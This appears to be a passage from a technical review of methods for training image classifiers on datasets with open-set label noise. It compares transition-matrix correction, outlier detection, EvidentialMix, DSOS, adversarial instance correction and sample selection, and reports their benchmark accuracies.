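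These results suggest that letting flip rates vary between groups of images mattered more than adding outside examples to the model. The share of outside images in the training data is uncertain, so the results do not measure the value of the outside row precisely. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose small-loss examples for each other, scored 89.89 on MS1MV0 without a transition matrix, higher than Extended T with one matrix.

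The face data also fit the method's assumptions poorly. Photographs of people who are not on the list show many different faces, and there is no obvious reason for them to form one cluster among 100,001. A full extended matrix for MS1MV0 would have about 10 billion entries, or about a thousand for every training image.

### One row for many outside classes

A single outside row describes the labels well only if all outside images receive them at similar rates. Suppose half of the outside images in the jasmine and cat dataset are leopards, which annotators always call cats, and half are orange blossoms, which they always call jasmine. The merged row is (0.5, 0.5), but leopards alone would have the row (0, 1). If the model gives a leopard probability 0.1 of being a cat and 0.9 of being outside, the merged row gives its label a weight of

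0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

The correct row gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10, so the wrong label counts almost twice as much as it should.

A separate matrix for each group of images could solve this if leopards and orange blossoms fell into different groups. But Extended T needs every group to contain an anchor point for every class. A group that contains only animals has no anchor for "truck", so the truck row of its matrix would come from some other image. The method therefore relies on the same features both to separate the classes when it looks for anchors and to leave every class in each of the two or three larger groups. Xia and colleagues tell the trainer to choose a number of groups with enough anchors, and say there is no known way to calculate the best number.

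Feng and colleagues take the more general route in *Unveiling Open-set Noise* and give every outside class its own row. With A known classes and B outside classes, their complete noise transition matrix has four blocks:

| True class | Recorded as a known class | Recorded as an outside class |
|---|---|---|
| Known | T_in, with A rows and A columns | 0 |
| Outside | T_out, with B rows and A columns | 0 |

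The zeros are there because every example in the dataset has a known-class label. For easy open-set noise, every entry of T_out is 1/A. For hard noise, each row has a single 1, in the column of the known class that the outside class most resembles. The matrix can also vary by input.

This matrix is square, but it has no inverse because B of its columns are all zeros. It also makes the ambiguity worse. With 50 known classes and 100 outside ones, for example, each input would have 150 unknown probabilities and only 50 label probabilities to determine them. Feng and colleagues use the matrix to define their noise ratios and prove their theorems about easy and hard noise, but they do not estimate it from data or train a network with it.

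There has been little work on trainable versions. *SimT*, a 2022 method for image segmentation, learns a non-square matrix with rows for outside classes and constrains its shape to make up for the missing information. Most recent estimators have kept the square matrix. Two from 2026, the selective-classification method of de Juan and colleagues and the *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, estimate only flips between known classes. For ordinary image classification, no later method that trains with an outside row seems to have replaced Extended T.

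## Finding outside examples and treating them separately

An extended matrix still models every wrong label with a single table of flip probabilities. Other methods drop that model and classify each example separately as correctly labeled, belonging to another known class, or coming from outside the class set. They repeat this check during training and differ mainly in how they treat a suspected outside example. Some reduce its weight, some leave it out, some soften its label, and one alters the image.

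### Why relabelling fails

A common way to correct closed-set noise is to replace the recorded label with the class the network predicts, so that a dog image labeled "cat" is relabeled "dog". This can't work for an image from outside the class set, such as a zoo map. The network can only predict known classes, so the new label is wrong too.

Relabelling can do more harm than keeping the original label. Many methods sharpen the prediction before using it as a label, typically by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the network gives a leopard probability 0.6 of being a cat and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. Sharpening raises the 0.6 to 0.95, and training on that target makes the network more confident on the next pass. If annotators had labelled the leopards at random, relabelling would replace inconsistent labels with consistent ones,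 turning easy open-set noise into hard open-set noise.

In their 2021 paper on instance correction, Xia and colleagues included Joint, a relabelling method that updates the labels and the network together. On CIFAR-10 with 40% CIFAR-100 images, Joint scored 67.3%. Forward correction scored 72.1%, and MentorNet, which leaves out the examples with the largest losses, scored 79.2%. With 80% house-number images, Joint scored 39.1% and MentorNet 64.9%.

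DivideMix (2020) has the same weakness. It splits the data by loss, discards the labels of the high-loss images and trains on its own sharpened predictions instead. A mislabelled dog and a zoo map that fits none of the classes can both have a high loss, and DivideMix then assigns a known class to each.

### Reducing its weight and pushing it away

The method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 never relabels anything. It works as follows:

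1. Train briefly on the recorded labels, then take each image's features from the layer before the softmax.
2. Among the images that share a label, compute each one's local outlier factor. This score compares how densely other images surround it with how densely they surround its neighbours. An isolated image gets a high score.
3. Repeat this every ten epochs, add up the scores and convert the total into a probability that the image is noisy. Images above 0.5 count as suspects.
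4. Give each suspect a weight of one minus that probability in the usual loss. Other images keep a weight of 1.
5. Add a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images. It pulls together the features of unsuspected images with the same label, and pushes apart images with different labels. It also pushes suspects away from unsuspected images.

The contrastive loss ignores pairs of two suspects, since a zoo map and a cartoon character need not resemble each other.

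The outlier score compares each image with a neighbourhood half the size of the set of images that share its label. It can therefore detect even a tight cluster of leopards among the images labelled "cat", provided that leopards make up less than half of those images. If they make up more than half, the real cats look like the outliers.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images mixed in. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

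| Treatment of suspects | Contrastive loss | 20% outside images | 40% outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced weight (full method) | yes | 81.96 | 79.28 |
| Full weight | yes | 76.97 | 74.45 |
| Zero weight | yes | 79.27 | 76.03 |
| Relabelled as a new class, "unknown" | no | 78.34 | 73.11 |
| Removed | no | 76.22 | 68.40 |

At 40% noise, the full method beat removal by almost 11 points, but removal explains only part of that gap, because the versions that removed or relabelled suspects also dropped the contrastive loss. When the contrastive loss was kept, setting the suspects' weight to zero lowered performance by only 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues attribute that drop to losing the clean images among the suspects, which are especially informative because they often lie near the boundary between classes.

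Relabelling suspected outside examples as "unknown" beat removing them by 4.7 points. The extra class gives the network a correct answer for an image such as a zoo map, which belongs to none of the known classes. Relabelling also keeps the image in training, so it can still help the network learn features.

Repeated detection mattered most. Detecting suspects only once lowered accuracy from 79.28% to 70.3%, and without detection it was 63.5%, about the same as plain cross-entropy. These differences are much larger than the likely variation between runs, since Wang and colleagues report 79.77% for the full method at the same settings in another table.

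The full method beat forward correction by 15 points in this test. But the truncated Lq loss and methods that train only on small-loss examples did about as well with the same kind of network and noise. The outlier scores and contrastive loss may therefore add little beyond the benefit of ignoring implausible labels.

### Leaving it out and relabelling the rest

A mislabelled dog is also an outlier among cats, so Wang and colleagues' method reduces its weight instead of learning from it as a dog. Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, in *EvidentialMix*, try to separate the two kinds of noise. They train two networks, one to sort the images and one to classify them:

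1. Train both networks briefly on the recorded labels.
2. Sort the images by the first network's loss. A small loss means clean, a large loss means closed-set noise, and a loss in between means outside.
3. Train the classifier on the clean images with their recorded labels and on the closed-set images with its own sharpened predictions. Leave out the suspected outside images for this epoch.
4. Update the labels with the classifier's predictions, retrain the sorting network on all the images, and return to step 2.

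The sorting network uses an evidential loss. Its outputs represent the amount of evidence for each class, and they can all be low at once. With ten classes and strong evidence for one of them (a probability of 0.91), the loss is 0.01 if the label matches that class and 1.81 if it doesn't. With no evidence for any class, the loss is 0.98, so an undecided network produces a loss in the middle. A leopard that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and that annotators also labelled "cat", has a small loss and passes as clean.

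Sachdeva and colleagues varied the share of open-set noise in CIFAR-10. They wrote their own version of Wang and colleagues' method because the original code was not public. The table gives accuracy at the end of training when 60% of the labels were wrong and the outside images came from CIFAR-100.

| Noise (60% in total) | Wang and colleagues' method | DivideMix | EvidentialMix |
|---|---|---|---|
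| All open-set | 78.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Half open-set, half closed-set | 55.2 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| All closed-set | 45.6 | 94.3 | 94.0 |

Under plain cross-entropy, outside images often did less harm than flipped labels. Here they do more harm to DivideMix and EvidentialMix, which can recover the true class of a mislabelled image if it belongs to a known class. These methods have 50,000 images of known classes to learn from when all the noise is closed-set, but only 20,000 when it is all open-set.

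EvidentialMix had the highest accuracy in 17 of 20 settings when each method was judged by its best epoch. At 30% noise, it finished training about 3 points ahead of DivideMix when all the noise came from CIFAR-100 images. But it also finished 1.1 points ahead when there were no outside images, so excluding such images can't explain the whole gain. When 60% of the images came from ImageNet32, it finished 1.6 points behind DivideMix, even though all the noise was open-set.

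### Softening its label

Albert and colleagues keep suspected outside images in training but replace their labels with nearly equal probabilities for all the classes. Their method, DSOS, needs only one network:

1. Train on the recorded labels until just after the first cut in the learning rate.
2. Average the network's prediction with the recorded label, and measure how spread out the result is, using −log of the sum of its squared entries.
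3. Treat an image as clean if this score is below log 2, or 0.69. Fit two overlapping distributions to the higher scores, the lower one for closed-set noise and the upper one for outside images.
4. Replace the labels of closed-set images with the network's predictions.
5. Soften each label according to how likely the image is to be an outside example.

The next table compares this score with the evidential loss for an image recorded as "cat" in a ten-class problem. A confident prediction gives one class a probability of 0.91.

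| Network's prediction | Evidential loss | DSOS score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, "cat" | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Confident, "dog" | 1.81 | 0.77 |
| Undecided | 0.98 | 1.12 |

Undecided images now have the highest scores instead of lying between the other two groups. This helps with difficult photographs of real cats. If the network gives "cat" probability 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly, the score is exactly 0.69, so any higher probability for "cat" keeps the image in the clean group.

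On CIFAR-100 with 20% open-set and 20% closed-set noise, the DSOS score detected outside images with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the evidential loss. It was slightly worse at detecting closed-set noise, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.90. Albert and colleagues accept this trade-off because most of the noise they found in web images was open-set.

The softening depends on a value v, which falls from 1 to 0 as the detector becomes more certain that an image is outside the class set. The method multiplies the label's entry by 20v and applies a softmax to the result. With 100 classes, the recorded label keeps 80% of the target at v = 0.3 and 36% at v = 0.2, but only 7% at v = 0.1. The method therefore discounts a label heavily only when the detector is fairly sure.

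Softening raised the best accuracy in this test from 68.1% to 70.5%. Earlier, when Wei and colleagues trained a network to favor no class for outside images they had added themselves, accuracy hardly changed. The difference makes sense, because DSOS replaces wrong labels already in the data.

### Altering the image to fit its label

A wolf labelled "dog" has ears and legs much like a dog's, and a method that discards the image loses this information. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* uses such look-alikes by adding some of them to the known class. Xia and colleagues instead keep the label and change the picture:

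1. Train with a method that leaves out the examples with the largest losses.
2. After a chosen number of epochs, divide all the images into clean and mislabelled ones.
3. Change the pixels of each mislabelled image slightly until the network predicts the recorded label. Each colour value can move by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
4. Continue training on the clean and altered images together.

The third step is a targeted adversarial attack, which is normally used to fool a classifier. The altered image of a wolf still looks like a wolf to a person. Xia and colleagues argue that the attack leaves the wolf's ears and legs intact and mostly changes patterns that people can't see but that networks use to classify images.

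The altered image fits its label only in the predictions of the network that guided the attack. If that network wrongly associates some pattern with dogs, the attack may add the same pattern to the wolf. Training on the altered image could then reinforce the mistake.

With outside images from other datasets, instance correction showed little measured benefit over MentorNet. It did better in seven of twelve settings and worse in five, averaging 0.4 points lower. At 40% noise it gained 0.4 to 0.5 points with all three kinds of outside image, but at 80% it lost 2.6 points with house numbers and 1.8 with ImageNet32 images. Xia and colleagues suggest that house numbers have too little in common with everyday objects for the alteration to work.

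The gains were larger on damaged CIFAR-10 images. When Gaussian noise covered 80% of the images, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.4%. But those images originally showed known classes, so the result is weak evidence about images that truly come from outside the class set. On real web images from WebVision, instance correction added 0.2 points to MentorNet and 0.7 points to another selection method, S2E.

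Adding the discarded images back unaltered shows what the attack contributes. With 40% CIFAR-100 images, S2E scored 73.5% without the discarded images, 68.8% with them added back unaltered, and 74.5% with them added back altered. The alteration seems to remove most of the harm from the discarded images, but the 1-point gain over leaving them out is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Adding more outside images

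Wei and colleagues' method adds outside images with changing random labels. It does not require detecting the outside examples already in the dataset, which keep their recorded labels. The trainer multiplies the loss on the added images by a chosen weight and adds the result to the loss on the original batch.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without forward correction of the original images, averaged over five runs.

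| Noise in the original data | Plain | Plain, images added | Forward | Forward, images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% outside images | 88.45 | 91.47 | 85.54 | 88.92 |
| 50% symmetric closed-set | 69.48 | 82.50 | 72.11 | 82.42 |
| 40% asymmetric closed-set | 78.34 | 90.00 | 84.46 | 88.50 |

With 40% outside images, forward correction was still about 2.5 points behind uncorrected training after the addition, so the added images don't remove the disadvantage of the estimated matrix.

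The closed-set results weaken the case for forward correction more. It beat plain cross-entropy by 6 points under asymmetric noise but fell 1.5 points behind when both were trained with the added images. Much of its original advantage may therefore have come from limiting memorisation, which the added images also do. The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. With the added images, forward correction still led by 3 points under 50% symmetric noise but trailed by 0.7 points under asymmetric noise.

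The addition also helped methods that select their training examples. With 40% outside images, Co-teaching rose from 89.9% to 91.9%, and JoCoR, which trains two networks to make similar predictions, rose from 88.8% to 91.7%. Wei and colleagues describe the method as needing little computation, but in their CIFAR tests it doubled the number of images in each training step.

The trainer also needs a collection of images that excludes the known classes. For Clothing1M, Wei and colleagues used ImageNet without its clothing classes, and the best-epoch accuracy of plain training rose from 70.2% to 72.5%. If they had left the clothing images in, the random labels on them would have been closed-set noise.

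### Two methods from January 2025

Two more recent methods sort the data into clean images, closed-set noise and outside examples, using different signs of an outside image.

*Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* presents RSS-MGM, a method that compares two versions of each image, one slightly altered and one heavily altered. It first sets aside the images it considers clean. For each of the others, it checks whether the network predicts the same class for both versions. If the predictions differ, it treats the image as outside the class set and discards it. If they match and the network is confident enough, it relabels the image. A zoo map might be discarded because it looks like a cat in one version and a truck in the other, but a leopard could look like a cat in both and be relabeled as one.

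According to the paper, RSS-MGM finds more clean images by combining two tests, but the formulas don't support this. The first test measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the prediction and the recorded label. When the label is a single class, this distance depends only on the predicted probability of that class, and the paper's threshold corresponds to a probability of about 0.58. The second test accepts images whose label has a predicted probability above 0.9. These images have all passed the first test already, so the second adds nothing unless the code differs from the paper.

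*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class. Softmax probabilities have to sum to one across the known classes, so a softmax classifier assigns even an outside image, such as a zoo map, to one of them. Separate classifiers can all reject the image. A second part of the network learns features for finding similar images, and the method treats an image as clean when its neighbours' predictions support its label.

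To find outside images, the method takes the probability of "no" for the recorded class and subtracts the highest probability of "no" among the other classes. It marks an image as outside if the difference is close to zero. Suppose the network gives a zoo map recorded as "cat" a probability of 0.97 for "not cat" and 0.99 for "not truck". The difference is −0.02, so the method flags the map. But it would also flag a dog recorded as "cat", which could have the same two probabilities. Subtracting the lowest probability of "no" among the other classes would separate the two images, because the probability of "not dog" would be low for the dog and high for the map.

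Both papers report results on CIFAR80N, which treats 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes as outside the class set. The table gives accuracy for the same type of seven-layer network, averaged over the last ten epochs. PNP is a 2022 method that predicts the type of noise affecting each image.

| Flipped labels among known classes | 20% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 29.4 | 4.2 | 22.3 |
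| DivideMix | 57.5 | 21.2 | 37.5 |
| PNP | 67.0 | 34.4 | 61.2 |
| RSS-MGM | 67.3 | 39.9 | 59.8 |
| Separate yes-or-no classifiers | 69.6 | 49.3 | 67.3 |

The method with separate classifiers did best in all three columns, by almost 10 points under the heaviest noise. RSS-MGM beat PNP under symmetric noise and under 20% asymmetric noise (67.0% against 65.5%), but did worse than PNP under 40% asymmetric noise.

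Better handling of outside images isn't the main reason for the top scores. Under 80% symmetric noise, the method with separate classifiers reached 34.0% after its warm-up, before it sorted any images. Training on the images it then judged clean raised the score to 47.0%, and the remaining parts added 2.4 points. The ablation doesn't measure the outside filter's effect separately.

After training, this method also recognised outside inputs, with an average AUC of 0.70. The best alternative in the comparison, a 2021 method called NGC, reached 0.65. The outside images in the test came from the same 20 classes as those in the training data, so recognising new classes could be harder.

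### Comparing methods under easy and hard noise

Most of these tests used outside images with labels unrelated to their content. Feng and colleagues tested four methods on CIFAR100-O under easy and hard open-set noise. One method, SSR, selects reliable images by comparing their features with those of their neighbours. It limits the harm from outside images by not relabelling them, though it has no detector for them.

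| Accuracy | 20% easy | 20% hard | 40% easy | 40% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.804 | 0.847 | 0.714 | 0.829 |
| SSR | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| EvidentialMix | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| DSOS | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.765 | 0.832 |
| DivideMix | 0.783 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.675 |

At 40% easy noise, SSR led EvidentialMix by almost 5 points and plain cross-entropy by 16. Under hard noise, SSR and EvidentialMix were practically tied. Good accuracy therefore does not require treating outside images separately, and avoiding bad relabelling may matter more. Three of the benchmark's five authors also developed SSR, so they may have been better at tuning it than the other methods.

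DivideMix scored 15 points below plain cross-entropy at 40% hard noise. That result fits the problem with guessed labels, although Feng and colleagues don't test the cause. DSOS scored only slightly higher than plain cross-entropy under hard noise. Its detector relies on uncertain predictions, which hard noise often doesn't produce.

The ranking can change with the dataset and the settings. In Albert and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with 60% outside images and 20% closed-set noise, EvidentialMix's accuracy fell to 10.5% by the end of training, compared with 26.0% for plain cross-entropy and 49.1% for DSOS. They ran EvidentialMix with their own training settings, which may not have suited it. Anyone who adopts one of these methods should therefore expect to tune it and compare it with plain training on verified images.

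### What the trainer gives up

On closed-set noise, forward correction provably leads to the clean classifier, given the right matrix and enough data. Feng and colleagues point out that selection methods have no such guarantee. More data may not correct the mistakes of selection methods either. If hairless cats are hard for the network to classify and have high losses, a small-loss rule could discard them however many the dataset contains. But outside examples also break the assumptions of the forward-correction proof, so on such data a trainer who chooses selection over correction gives up less than it first appears.

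These methods are also more complicated and can take much longer to train. EvidentialMix needs two networks, a mixture of 20 distributions to sort the losses, and cut-offs to separate the three groups. On the 50-class version of WebVision, Albert and colleagues measured training times of 83 hours for DivideMix, 19 for DSOS and 16 for mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels without sorting the examples.

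It is also hard to tell which part of a method produces the gain, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. On the same web images, DSOS with one network scored 77.8% and forward correction scored 61.1%, but mixup alone scored 75.4%. The forward-correction result came from an older comparison, and most of the 17-point gap may not come from finding outside images. To measure how much finding them contributes, a trainer would have to run the same recipe without that step.
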